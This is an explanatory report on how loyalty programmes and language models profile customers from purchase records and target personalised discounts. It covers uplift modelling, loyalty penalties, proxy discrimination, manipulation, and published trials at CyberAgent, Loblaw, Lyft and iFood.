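# Personalised pricing and reward targeting by language models in loyalty programmes: fairness and manipulation

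## How loyalty programmes set individual prices and rewards

A loyalty programme gives its members discounts, points or other rewards and records what they buy. Such schemes date from the late eighteenth century, according to *The Loyalty Trap* (Levine and Nguyen, 2025), a critical study by two former officials of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. For most of that history, members collected tokens, coupons or paper stamps, and the shop learned little about who they were. Today members scan a card, type in a phone number or order through an app, so the retailer can link each purchase to a person. By 2025, McDonald's loyalty programme had more than 185 million active members in 60 markets.

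With records like these, a retailer can vary its terms from one customer to the next. The single posted price is a fairly recent custom. Spivack (2026), in *The Price is Right*, a paper for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, repeats the common account that American Quakers introduced it in the mid-to-late nineteenth century. Before then, buyers haggled and could at least watch the seller negotiate, whereas a programme member usually does not know what information the retailer has or what other members pay.

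Loyalty programmes have long used statistical software to sort customers. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, can now do some of this work, and developers can train them further on purchase records.

### From purchase record to offer

Setting individual prices and rewards starts with a record of what each member bought, where, when and at what price, and often much more. *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026), written for two US privacy and consumer groups, distinguishes first-party data, which the retailer collects itself, from third-party data, which it buys from data brokers. First-party data can include every touchscreen gesture in a grocery app. Spivack adds abandoned shopping carts, location, device type and language.

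The retailer uses the record to build a profile, which contains guesses as well as facts. Levine and Nguyen cite a Consumer Reports investigation of the US grocery chain Kroger, in which one member's profile ran to 62 pages and included inferences about income, gender, household size and education. McDonald's reserves the right in its privacy policy to predict customers' "psychological trends", intelligence and aptitudes, though it may not do so in practice.

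The retailer then predicts how the member will respond to an offer. It would most like to know the member's willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy. This depends only partly on income. Geoghegan and colleagues point out that someone who badly needs a product may pay more than a richer person who does not.

The next step is reward targeting, which means choosing which customers receive which discount, points offer or other reward, and which receive none. A retailer might send a voucher to a member who has not shopped for two months and nothing to a member who comes every Saturday. Finally, the programme delivers the offer in a message, which can be an email, a phone notification, a coupon at the till, or a product's place in search results. It then adds whatever the member does next to the record.

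Companies invest in this cycle because members buy more often. McDonald's told investors that an average customer visits 10.5 times in the year before joining its programme and 26 times in the year after. This comparison cannot show how much of the rise the programme caused, because people may well join when they have already started to visit more.

### One item, two prices

Members who are not sent a discount pay more than those who are, just as if the shop had charged them a higher price. Suppose a shop lists an item at 5 dollars and sends a 1-dollar coupon to half of its members. If everyone with a coupon uses it, those members pay 4 dollars and the others pay 5. The shop would collect the same money from the same people if it listed the item at 4 dollars and charged the second half 1 dollar extra.

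It is useful to define a personalised price as the price a customer pays, after any discount, when that price depends on data about the individual customer. If a shop uses purchase records to choose which half of its customers receive a coupon, the prices with and without the coupon are both personalised, even though the shelf label shows 5 dollars to everyone.

Whether the members without coupons are worse off than they would be if the shop had no coupons depends on what it would then have charged everyone. If it would have charged 5 dollars, the coupons save half the members a dollar and the other half pay the same. If it would have charged 4.50, half pay 50 cents less with the coupons in place and half pay 50 cents more. Economists measure such changes by consumer surplus, the difference between the most that customers were willing to pay and what they did pay, summed over customers. A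 member willing to pay 6 dollars contributes 2 dollars of surplus with the coupon and 1 dollar without it.

Much of the argument between retailers and their critics is about this missing baseline. In *Competition is at the Center of Pricing, Not Personal Data* (2026), the Retail Industry Leaders Association (RILA), a US trade group, denies that retailers use personal data "to raise prices on individual shoppers". The National Retail Federation, a larger trade group, describes the practice as "targeted discounts, not targeted price hikes" in its list of myths about algorithmic pricing. A law firm's webinar summary, *Pricing 101* (2026), describes personal offers as adjustments to a base price that applies to everyone. Geoghegan and colleagues reply that a retailer can raise the base price for all shoppers and then give them unequal discounts. Even if the trade groups' denials are wholly accurate,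 the 5-dollar item can still have two prices, because a retailer can charge them without raising anyone's listed price.

Shoppers easily confuse personalised prices with several other practices that vary the price of the same item. A dynamic price, for example, changes with time, stock or demand but is the same for everyone at a given moment, like a taxi fare that rises for all riders when it rains. A price can be both dynamic and personalised, as when a rider gets a personal discount on a rush-hour fare.

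In a random price test, the seller shows different prices to randomly chosen shoppers to learn how sales respond. The US grocery delivery company Instacart hosted such tests until it ended them in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some customers saw a slightly higher price for an item and others a slightly lower one. Instacart said that the tests never used personal data or individual shopping behaviour. In his *Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, Lee Hepner (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, conceded that the company had a point in distinguishing the tests from personal pricing, but added that the distinction does not matter to a shopper who is offered a different price from a neighbour.

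Group discounts, such as student or senior rates, depend on a fact about the customer. They differ from personalised prices because the shop advertises the discount and its condition, and everyone who meets the condition pays the same. Hepner would exempt them from a ban on personalised pricing, along with loyalty programmes that offer their benefits on equal terms to all members. NRF's *How retail pricing, loyalty programs and electronic shelf labels really work* (2026) similarly describes loyalty programmes as offering "equal terms to every person who voluntarily enrolls". Yet NRF, a trade group, also defends "data-driven discounts" and personalised offers. Both descriptions can fit one programme if every member earns points at the same rate but receives different coupons.

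### The dispute over names

Critics call personalised pricing "surveillance pricing", and the FTC adopted that name in July 2024 when it ordered eight companies to provide information about the practice. Two commissioners voted for the orders but objected to the name. Andrew Ferguson (2024), in his *Concurring Statement*, called it "an unfortunate exercise in question begging" because it implied wrongdoing before the FTC had investigated. Melissa Holyoak (2024), in her own *Concurring Statement*, asked for neutral terms. Ferguson now chairs the FTC, and its latest proposals use the term "personalized pricing".

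Advocates consider that phrase the loaded one. Geoghegan and colleagues note that many companies prefer it, and Novak (2026) writes in the Gizmodo glossary *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* that it makes the practice sound more innocuous. He concedes that all the available labels are political.

The dispute is partly about tone, but the definitions also differ in what they cover. Geoghegan and colleagues count unequal discounts as surveillance pricing, while *Pricing 101* distinguishes loyalty programmes and targeted promotions from it. An FTC announcement of August 2026 defines personalised pricing as the use of personal data to set prices by what a company believes a customer is willing to spend, which would seem to exclude a birthday voucher. A retailer can therefore deny "surveillance pricing" in good faith while critics using a different definition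 accuse it of the practice. These differences also affect any estimate of how common the practice is. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) acknowledges that the present extent of its use "is not well understood".

### Choosing who gets the discount

Before language models, retailers mostly grouped customers into segments by shared features and gave everyone in a segment the same offer. A segment can be as broad as "teachers" or as narrow as Spivack's example of new parents who earn over 80,000 dollars and buy groceries online at least once a month. The method's weakness is that retailers can't tell from a customer's segment whether a coupon would change what that customer does.

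Uplift models address that question by estimating uplift, the increase in a customer's chance of buying that an offer causes. No retailer can observe the same customer both with and without the same coupon, so analysts send coupons to a random share of customers and estimate the uplift for each type of customer by comparing recipients with similar customers who got none. If the 5-dollar item costs the shop 3 dollars, the shop earns 2 dollars on a full-price sale and 1 dollar on a sale with the coupon.

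| Member | Chance of buying without coupon | Chance with coupon | Uplift | Expected profit without coupon | Expected profit with coupon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular buyer | 90% | 92% | 2 points | $1.80 | $0.92 |
| Occasional buyer | 20% | 45% | 25 points | $0.40 | $0.45 |

An uplift model sends the coupon to the occasional buyer. A model that selects the customers most likely to buy would send it to the regular, who has a 92% chance of using it, and the shop would lose 88 cents on average.

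With more data, the shop can also choose the size of the discount. It estimates a response curve, which is the chance that a customer buys at each discount size, and multiplies each chance by the profit left after that discount. If a 50-cent coupon would give the occasional buyer a 35% chance of buying, the expected profit is about 53 cents, which is more than with the larger coupon.

The regular buyer in the table pays a dollar more than the occasional one for the same item. This is a loyalty penalty, meaning worse terms for customers who are likely to buy anyway. A retailer can impose one simply by trying to limit what it spends on coupons. Staff at the FTC (2025) gave the hypothetical example of a pharmacy that leaves its routine customers out of a promotion on over-the-counter medicines and sends the discount codes to infrequent buyers. Ferguson (2025), in his *Dissenting Statement*,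 objected that the agency had published "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". The incentive is real, though. Geoghegan and colleagues quote a pricing vendor that offers to help companies "avoid over-discounting customers who would have purchased anyway".

### Where a language model can enter

A language model can take part in this process at four points. One is describing the customer. From a list of purchases, it can write a plain summary such as "cooks for a family, has recently cut out gluten". Analysts who build segments have to decide in advance which features matter, but a language model can use general knowledge from its training text. It may therefore connect test strips and sugar-free biscuits with diabetes without being asked to look for illness.

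A language model can also estimate from the profile how likely the member is to accept a given offer. It can choose the offer itself, working from instructions that a marketing manager might give to a junior colleague, such as "win this customer back, but spend no more than 2 dollars". It can also write or speak to the customer. Older systems filled a name into a fixed template, whereas a language model can compose a different message for each member and, as a shopping assistant, answer questions and respond to hesitation.

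A company may use a language model at one of these points and ordinary statistics at the others, and the risks depend on where the model is used. A model that only drafts emails may mislead customers with its wording but has no influence on who gets the discount, whereas errors and biases in a model that only estimates customers' responses can feed into the price. Public documents seldom make clear which kind of software is involved. FTC staff write of "machine learning and artificial intelligence", and Geoghegan and colleagues of algorithms "sometimes assisted by AI". A report of "AI pricing" is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a language model was involved.

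### Discrimination and manipulation

Economists use "price discrimination" to mean charging buyers different prices according to their willingness to pay. The term is neutral and includes student discounts. Discrimination as a moral and legal concern is narrower. It means treating people worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex, or producing a pattern of worse outcomes for people with that trait.

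Discrimination is direct when the system uses the protected trait itself. Some retailers hold the data to do this. Levine and Nguyen report that the department store Macy's tracks ethnic origin, though this does not prove that the data affects anyone's price. More often the concern is a proxy, a piece of data, such as a postcode or a product bought, that stands in for a protected trait. Geoghegan and colleagues cite a 2015 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found higher prices for test preparation courses in Asian-majority ZIP codes. A seller can produce such a pattern without recording anyone's race, and deleting race from the data would not remove it. Researchers often look for discrimination with a paired test, which compares a system's results for two cases that differ in only one trait. This test would miss a postcode proxy if the two customers differed only in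 race, because they would share a postcode and get the same price.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a customer's judgement, whereas ordinary persuasion appeals to it. A message that coffee costs a dollar less this week gives the customer a true reason to buy, which they can weigh and reject. A false claim that the offer ends tonight works only on people who do not know it is false. An offer can also exploit a weakness without any false claim. In another hypothetical case from the FTC staff, a betting site detects that a visitor is about to close the page and shows a pop-up of popular matches to keep them there.

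Many loyalty programme practices fall between these cases. Levine and Nguyen compare streaks, timed bonuses and games of chance to slot machines, because members keep playing to avoid wasting the effort they have already spent. They argue for this comparison rather than measuring it, and a streak that ends in a free coffee may be a harmless game for one member and a harmful habit for another. The closest thing to a settled category is the "dark pattern", an interface design that coerces, steers or deceives users into choices they did not intend and that may harm them. A conversation with a language model has few buttons or menus to inspect, so deciding whether it contains a dark pattern depends on what the model recommends and how it words the recommendation.

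Steering means using the selection, order or wording of options to direct a customer towards a choice that benefits the seller. Every shop has to display some products more prominently than others, so steering alone is not manipulation. It comes closer to manipulation when the customer mistakes it for something else, for instance when an assistant presents the product with the highest margin as impartial advice. Steering can also lead customers to pay different amounts without personalised prices. In another of the FTC staff's hypothetical examples, a shop infers that a customer is a new parent and puts the more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. The parent is then likely to spend more, even though each thermometer costs the same for everyone.

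## What language models infer from purchase records

A shop that wants to show expensive thermometers to new parents must first work out who they are. Few customers volunteer such facts, so the shop infers them from what people buy. A language model can express this kind of inference in a short phrase, such as "education-focused parent of a school-age child".

### Profiling the customers of a Japanese bank

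That description comes from Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito's *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026), which reports on software that the Tokyo internet company CyberAgent built for a major Japanese bank. The software profiles tens of millions of people for advertising and audience analysis. Bank staff used to read customers' transactions and write the descriptions by hand, which was practical for only a few audiences. A bank's records show payments rather than products, but as with a loyalty programme's records, the problem is how to turn a long list of transactions into a statement about a person.

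CyberAgent's pipeline automates the work by interpreting each common purchase once and applying that interpretation to every customer who made it. Mitsuhashi and colleagues estimate that giving a language model each customer's history in turn would cost between a tenth of a cent and one cent per customer, or $10,000 to $100,000 for the whole bank, and the bank would have to pay again whenever it updated the profiles. The model would also describe the same behaviour differently for different customers, which would make the results hard to search.

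The pipeline first matches payees to registered companies, because the bank's records may identify a payee only by a cryptic string of phonetic characters. It leaves out any string that could refer to several companies. A language model then decides whether it needs a web search to understand the company's name, and rewrites the name as a plain description, such as a company that provides housekeeping, babysitting and care for the elderly.

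Ordinary statistical software then looks for patterns that recur across many customers. In shopping data, a pattern is one or more items that the same person buys within a certain period. Baby formula, nappies and a cot together suggest a new baby far more strongly than any one of them alone. In the bank's data, a pattern is the other party to a payment plus the payment's direction. The direction matters because someone who pays a music school is probably a pupil or a parent, while someone it pays probably teaches there.

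A language model reads each pattern once and infers what kind of person it fits. For the bank, it fills in seven fixed traits, including occupation, retirement and having children, and may answer "unknown" to any of them. It also writes free-text guesses about demographic traits, habits and recent life events. It scores each of these guesses from 0 to 1, estimating how common the trait is among people who match the pattern. For customers who pay the household-services company, the top guess was a busy parent in a two-income home (about 0.45), followed by someone easing the burden of caring for an elderly relative (about 0.25). Mitsuhashi and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate probabilities. A marketer can set a high cut-off to get a shorter, more reliable list of customers, or a low one to reach more people.

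In the last step, the software groups similar guesses and a language model gives each group a short name, which becomes a searchable tag. The bank started with about 149 tags, on subjects including occupation, property ownership, medical care and inheritance planning. Each customer receives the tags of every pattern in their record, and marketing staff can search for customers by describing them in ordinary language.

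The method is cheap because people's payments overlap so much. About 50,000 patterns cover most of the transactions of tens of millions of customers, so the language model has roughly 600 times fewer cases to process. This cuts the cost by a factor of about 300, which would reduce the estimate above for profiling all the bank's customers to roughly 30 to 330 dollars. Updates are also cheap because the model has to process only new patterns. At these prices, a company has little financial reason to limit profiling to its most valuable customers.

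However, the profiles can be based on little data. Customers average about five transactions in six months, and the patterns that remain after the exclusions cover 82.6% of transactions. Mitsuhashi and colleagues calculate that more than 99.9% of customers match at least one pattern, but they assume that a customer's transactions are independent, and little can be inferred about a customer from a single match.

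The designers left sexual orientation off the list of traits from the start and dropped the corresponding question from their test survey. They kept health. When the team ran the pipeline on Amazon purchases, the model took a personal-development workbook as a sign that the buyer had "recently initiated a mental health or therapy journey", with a score of 0.45. Another tag marked 84 products as signs of a new medication or treatment. Mitsuhashi and colleagues warn that such data can lead to discrimination in adverts for housing or jobs. They assign responsibility for preventing it to whoever sets the targeting policy, although the people who design the tags have already decided which sensitive facts a marketer can search for.

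### How accurate the inferences are

The bank's data are confidential, so the published accuracy test uses a public collection of Amazon purchase histories from about 5,000 US customers. These volunteers also answered a survey about themselves, so researchers can check the inferences against their answers.

The test uses AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen customer who has diabetes than to a randomly chosen customer who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. AUC measures only how well the model ranks people, so an AUC of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the model's answers are right.

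A language model estimated ten facts about each of 3,781 customers, once from the full purchase history and once from only the tags and fixed traits that the pipeline had produced. The average AUC was 0.611 both times. Compressing a history into tags therefore lost little accuracy, but accuracy was low even with the full history. Pregnancy was the easiest fact to infer from the tags, with an AUC of 0.78, while the results for job loss and divorce were too close to chance to show that the model could infer them. The bank's system uses a different model, different data and mostly different traits, so its accuracy remains unknown.

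Purchase records can reveal more than these figures suggest. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, analysed 4,248 customers from the same collection without a language model. They used only whether each customer had ever bought something in each of 1,619 product categories. For each trait, they trained a simple statistical model on 80% of the customers and tested it on the other 20%. The AUC was 0.91 for identifying women, 0.81 for Black customers, 0.79 for White customers and 0.76 for Asian customers.

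The table compares the two studies on the ten facts in the CyberAgent test, four of which Berke and colleagues also examined.

| Fact from the survey | AUC, language model using tags and fixed traits | AUC, simple trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Became pregnant | 0.78 | – |
| Had a child | 0.74 | – |
| Wheelchair use | 0.71 | – |
| Diabetes | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Marijuana use | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Divorce | 0.57 | – |
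| Alcohol use | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Cigarette use | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Moved home | 0.52 | – |
| Lost a job | 0.52 | – |

The older kind of software did much better on smoking, though the comparison is rough because the studies selected customers differently. It had the advantage of learning from thousands of customers who had said whether they or someone in their household smoked, whereas the language model had only its general knowledge of what smokers buy. A language model is more convenient for the retailer because it needs no survey answers and can look for traits that no survey covered. Berke and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because a large company has far more data and could use better models.

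The table gives an AUC of 0.61 for diabetes. The survey asked whether anyone in the household had diabetes, so one person's illness was often matched with another person's shopping. The AUC of over 0.8 in the paper's abstract is for people who live alone and do not share their account, for whom it was 0.82. Only 61 of the 898 people in that group had diabetes, and the test used about a fifth of all customers, so the figure probably depends on about a dozen people with diabetes. It suggests that a personal purchase record reveals more than a shared one, but it is too uncertain to show how much more.

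Berke and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes when a company sees more kinds of purchase. With a random 1% of the product categories, the AUC for identifying women was 0.62. It reached 0.85 with 15% of the categories and then rose slowly to 0.91. For race and diabetes, the AUC was still rising when all the categories had been included. Book purchases alone gave an AUC of 0.58 for identifying Black customers, compared with 0.81 for all products. More data did not always help, and adding shoe purchases to book purchases slightly worsened the results for diabetes. The overall trend matters for loyalty programmes that cover several kinds of shop, because a card that works at a supermarket, a pharmacy and a clothing chain collects a broader record than any of the three could alone.

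Some of the revealing purchases are obvious, such as containers for used needles as a sign of diabetes, but others are not. The model rated customers who bought pickles as more likely to be White and less likely to be Black. A few associations may be flukes of a small sample, since shower caps were a stronger sign of diabetes in the model than needle containers. Customers can't easily protect themselves by shopping carefully, because they can't know which products a model will use to infer these traits.

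### Where language models do poorly

Sellers who want to estimate a customer's willingness to pay would like to know the customer's income, but language models have so far been bad at guessing it. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) tested this in a side experiment in *πCreds*, a paper about letting people prove facts about themselves without revealing the underlying records. They gave small language models lists of 10 to 50 Amazon purchases and asked which of six brackets the buyer's household income fell in. The best model was off by 1.2 to 1.7 brackets on average. If incomes were spread evenly across the six brackets, always guessing the third would be off by 1.5 on average. Longer lists did not help, and the error was larger with 50 purchases than with 10. The models' small size probably does not fully explain these errors, because the larger model that Mitsuhashi and colleagues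 used was still off by about 1.25 brackets on purchase histories from the same collection.

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could work out people's traits from the adverts they see. This is possible in principle because advertising platforms show different adverts to different kinds of people. The team used 435,000 adverts that 891 Australian volunteers had seen on Facebook. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advert, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the viewer, and combined the summaries into a profile.

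The model identified gender correctly for 75% of people. It chose the right age bracket out of seven for 41%, and was off by less than one bracket on average. It named the preferred political party for 40%, twice the rate of random guesses weighted by each party's national support. But it chose the right income bracket out of twelve for only 9%, no better than always guessing the most common bracket. Its wrong answers were slightly closer to the truth than that guess, so the adverts may reveal a little about income.

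People also find the task hard. When Chen and colleagues asked six human judges to assess 100 browsing sessions, the judges named the right income bracket 8.5% of the time. They got gender right in 74% of sessions, roughly the same as newer language models such as GPT-5. On education, the best model was right in 51% of sessions and the judges in 34%. The researchers worry most that a browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could collect adverts and build profiles without the user noticing. They show that this is feasible but don't show that any extension does it.

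A retailer that guesses members' incomes poorly may still be able to set accurate personalised prices. If it can see whether a member buys at full price or waits for a coupon, it has more direct evidence of willingness to pay than income would provide.

### Loblaw's shopper profiles

Loblaw, Canada's largest grocer and owner of the PC Optimum loyalty programme, is unusual in having said publicly that a language model builds its customer profiles. In a podcast interview, Omnitalk Retail's *Loblaw's Lauren Steinberg On Multi-Agent AI, In-Store Screens & The Search Revolution* (2025), its chief digital officer said that Loblaw combines customers' purchases with data on their behaviour and uses a language model to "develop a really rich customer profile" covering diet, lifestyle and demographic information. Other AI programs, she said, work out what types of product the customer would like and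 match them to items in the shops. The system then filters the results so that a vegetarian, for example, does not see the meat version of a dish.

Steinberg had described the system in an earlier LinkedIn post, which the trade publication RTIH reported in *Loblaw Companies approach to personalisation pays off*. According to the post, the profile also includes guesses about the shopper's family size and how adventurous their tastes in food are. The language model assembles the profile when a customer logs in to the online grocery service, and the system composes a personal page before the customer starts to scroll. Loblaw thus seems to work customer by customer, an approach CyberAgent avoided because of its cost. Steinberg wrote that the cost had been prohibitive only six months before.

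By her account, customers put 3.8% more items in their carts and the average order rose by 3 dollars. She had told Sagan (2024), in *Loblaw's digital czar has big plans for all that data*, that customers with an earlier version of the system spent up to 8 dollars more per order than a control group, though the difference was usually smaller. These sales figures don't show that the profiles are accurate, because a couple whom the system mistakes for a family of five might well spend more as a result. Loblaw has not published any test of the profiles' accuracy.

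Steinberg did not describe using the profiles to set prices either, but they do influence which products each shopper sees first. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, described one version in which keen bakers saw ingredients and equipment, people who liked to host but not to bake saw ready-made brownies, and budget-conscious shoppers saw items on sale. Shoppers the system does not class as budget-conscious can presumably buy the same sale items, but they have to look for them.

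Steinberg also told Sagan that Loblaw's advertising business used only PC Optimum data and no financial or health data. A model could still infer health information from purchases, since someone's groceries may suggest an illness. Steinberg planned to extend the personalisation system to Shoppers Drug Mart, the company's pharmacy chain.

### Sensitive facts and hidden errors

A correct inference can harm a customer by exposing something private. A woman who has told nobody that she is pregnant may not want her supermarket to work it out, let alone to show baby products on a screen her family shares. She agreed to let the shop record her purchases, but may never have considered what the shop could infer from them together. This risk grows as models improve and as loyalty programmes cover more kinds of shop.

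Wrong inferences do a different kind of harm, and they can be very common even when a model performs well. Suppose 100 of a programme's 1,000 members have diabetes and a model identifies them with an AUC of about 0.8. With a typical cut-off, it would flag about 70 of those 100 members and about 225 of the other 900, so roughly three-quarters of the flagged members would not have diabetes. People with diabetes would still be more than twice as common among them as in the whole membership, so a list of them could be profitable and the retailer would have little commercial reason to correct it.

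A system that infers traits from purchase patterns repeats each mistake across many customers. If the bank's system tags everyone who pays the household-services company as a busy working parent, it will also tag people who are paying for a parent's care. Shared accounts cause further errors because the system attributes one person's shopping to another. Customers see only the resulting page or offer, so they cannot tell when it is based on a false inference about them. They can rarely check their profiles, although Consumer Reports did find errors in those Kroger kept.

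More accurate models would make fewer false inferences but also more true ones about things that customers would rather keep private. Letting customers see and correct their profiles would help with the errors, but it would do little for someone who does not want the retailer to hold the information at all. That person's only real remedy is deletion. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that Loblaw took an unreasonable amount of time to deal with requests to delete PC Optimum accounts. The company also kept members' purchase histories after deleting their accounts, according to a summary of the findings by the law firm Reed Smith. Loblaw had removed names and email addresses from those histories, but the commissioner concluded that this was not enough to make them anonymous.

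## Trials of models that decide who gets a discount

A profile changes what a customer pays only when a system turns it into an offer. Several companies have published trials of systems that do this. In one, a language model estimates how customers will respond to each size of discount. *LCM-Promo* (Midavaine, Fok and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which the technology group Prosus developed with the Brazilian food delivery company iFood. The model belongs to a family that Prosus trains on shopping records from the companies in its group (Prosus, 2025). iFood uses LCM-Promo to win back customers who have stopped ordering. Although this is not a loyalty programme with cards and points, iFood faces the same decision as a retailer that runs one, because it has a long record of what each person bought and a fixed sum to spend on discounts.

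### From a customer summary to a response curve

An earlier model condenses a customer's order history into a short summary of their behaviour. LCM-Promo receives this summary with the day, the meal (lunch or dinner) and a list of available discounts, each labelled with a letter. The language model has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. It predicts a single letter. The software then takes the probability the model gives each listed letter and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

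Midavaine and colleagues interpret each probability as the chance that this discount is the smallest one at which the customer would buy. An extra label covers customers who would not buy at any discount on the list. Let q_0 be the probability that the customer would buy with no discount, q_1 the probability that they would need the smallest discount, and so on. Anyone who would buy with 10% off would also buy with 20% off, so the chance of a purchase at discount k is the sum of the probabilities up to that point:

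r_k = q_0 + q_1 + ... + q_k

These sums make up the response curve. The curve cannot fall as the discount grows, because each step adds a probability, which cannot be negative. A model that estimated each discount separately might predict, by chance, that 20% off sells less than 10% off. The uplift from discount k is r_k minus r_0.

The training data fit this interpretation imperfectly. The model learned from past orders, and the discount a customer used may be larger than the one they needed. Someone who ordered with 20% off might have ordered at full price. Midavaine and colleagues use the observed discount as a proxy for the smallest one that would have worked, reasoning that lapsed customers may see several offers in a month but typically order at most once. Even so, if iFood used to send mostly large discounts to a certain kind of customer, the model may have learned that such customers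 need large discounts.

### Two customers and a limited budget

Suppose that the only choices are no discount, 10% off and 20% off, and that the model has produced these probabilities for two customers.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Would buy with no discount (q_0) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Would need 10% off (q_1) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Would need 20% off (q_2) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Would not buy | 0.20 | 0.40 |
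| Chance of buying with no discount (r_0) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Chance of buying with 10% off (r_1) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Chance of buying with 20% off (r_2) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Uplift from 20% off | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A separate program, the allocator, uses the response curves to divide the budget. iFood's allocator draws on *E-Commerce Promotions Personalization via Online Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Uplift Modeling* (Albert and Goldenberg, 2021), a paper based on work at the travel company Booking.com. The allocator must choose one option for each customer, which can be no offer, to produce as many extra purchases in total as the budget allows. Mathematicians call this a multiple-choice knapsack problem because it resembles filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items when you may take only one from each group.

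With millions of customers, no computer could check every combination of offers. Albert and Goldenberg's method instead calculates the extra purchases each offer brings relative to its cost, and does the same for each step up from a smaller discount to a larger one. It sets a single cut-off for all customers, at the level where the expected cost equals the budget. Each customer gets the largest discount whose last step up meets the cut-off.

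If A and B each place a 10-dollar order when they buy, a 20% discount costs the company 2 dollars per order. B would use the discount 60% of the time, so offering it to B costs 1.20 dollars on average. It brings an average of half an extra purchase, which works out to 2.40 dollars per extra purchase. Offering it to A costs 1.60 dollars on average and brings a tenth of an extra purchase, or 16 dollars per extra purchase. Of that 1.60 dollars, 1.40 would go on purchases A would have made anyway. With 1.20 dollars to spend, the allocator gives only B the discount.

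A larger budget would not necessarily get A a discount. Albert and Goldenberg define the cost of an offer as the revenue the company loses compared with making no offer. If the whole 10 dollars counts as revenue, B's discount pays for itself, since expected revenue from B rises from 1 dollar to 4.80. Expected revenue from A falls from 7 dollars to 6.40, and even a 10% discount would reduce it to 6.75. A company maximising revenue would therefore give A no discount however large its budget, while one maximising orders would eventually give A a discount, after it had run out of better uses for the money.

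In a randomised trial at Booking.com, all three levels of discount raised purchases but lost money overall. Albert and Goldenberg then looked for a set of offers with a total cost of zero, in which profitable discounts would fund the others. In their solution for 200,000 customers, 19.7% would receive no discount. They calculated this from predicted responses rather than by sending the offers, and they do not describe the customers who were left out.

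### A loyalty penalty that nobody intended

Customer A, who usually buys, pays 10 dollars, and B, who seldom does, pays 8. This is a loyalty penalty, although the calculation makes no reference to loyalty and nobody intended to punish A. The company asked for the most extra purchases per dollar, and a customer who already buys 70% of the time can make few extra purchases. As Kadıoğlu and Michalský (2024) explain in *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth*, marketers call such people "sure things" and those who buy only with an offer "persuadables". Deleting membership length from the data would not remove the penalty, because the model could still predict from other records that A is likely to buy.

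An analysis at the US ride-hailing company Lyft found that this objective can turn a reward for loyalty into a penalty. In *Next Best Action*, Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) used 68 weeks of records and no language model. They divided riders into eight groups by how recently they had ridden, how often, and how much they had spent. Lyft had been giving relatively more coupons to its "champions", who scored high on all three, and to other frequent riders. But a coupon only marginally increased the week's value from a champion, while it nearly tripled the value from "hibernating" riders, who had spent a lot but had ridden rarely and not recently. The researchers recommended moving some coupons from champions and loyal riders to new and lapsed ones.

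Ramachandiran and colleagues estimate that this policy would raise the long-term value of customers to Lyft by 19%, but they calculated the figure from past data and did not try the policy on riders. When they removed the limit on the number of coupons, every group received some, so the frequent riders lost out because coupons were scarce. A company could also use the method to avoid a loyalty penalty by guaranteeing each group a minimum share of coupons, and to calculate how much value it would lose by doing so. They publish no results with such a guarantee.

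Whether the penalty is unfair depends partly on why a customer buys reliably. The customer may be well off and fond of the food, or may have a disability that makes cooking hard, and the response curve would be the same in both cases.

### The test in Brazil

iFood tested LCM-Promo for one month on lapsed customers across Brazil. It randomly assigned 10% of them to the new system and 90% to the existing one, which forecast orders for each combination of customer segment and promotion from a moving average of recent results. Both groups had the same budget limit and the same allocator, so only the forecasts of customers' responses differed.

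Conversion, the rate at which customers placed an order, was 1% higher with LCM-Promo, and the total cost of promotions was 6% lower. The 1% is a relative increase, so if 1,000 customers would have ordered under the old system, about 1,010 would under the new one. iFood therefore spent about 7% less on promotions for each customer it won back. Midavaine and colleagues give neither the number of customers nor a margin of error, so it is hard to judge whether the 1% gain could be due to chance. iFood went on to use the system for all lapsed customers.

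LCM-Promo reduced the total discounts customers received, although Prosus's chief executive, Fabricio Bloisi, had compared the company's shopping models to a personal shopper that "costs consumers nothing extra". Customers do not pay to use the model. Some probably got better offers than before and others worse, but the published results do not show which customers these were.

To keep the computing manageable, LCM-Promo set offers for groups of customers rather than for individuals. iFood grouped customers by city, meal and stage in their history with the company, then ran the language model on a random sample from each group and averaged the response curves. This produced more than 1,000 groups, compared with about 50 segments under the old system. A customer like A would therefore get a generous discount if most of the group resembled B. These are still personalised prices, because the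 group depends on data about the customer, but they are much coarser than the individual summaries would allow. Grouping by city also makes discounts depend on location. In a country where cities differ greatly in wealth and racial make-up, a city can act as a proxy for either, and Midavaine and colleagues do not report how discounts varied between cities.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the language model. The old system could handle only a few segments, because it had to gather fresh data for every combination of segment and promotion. The new system changed both the forecasting method and the number of segments, and finer segments might have improved the results with any forecasting method.

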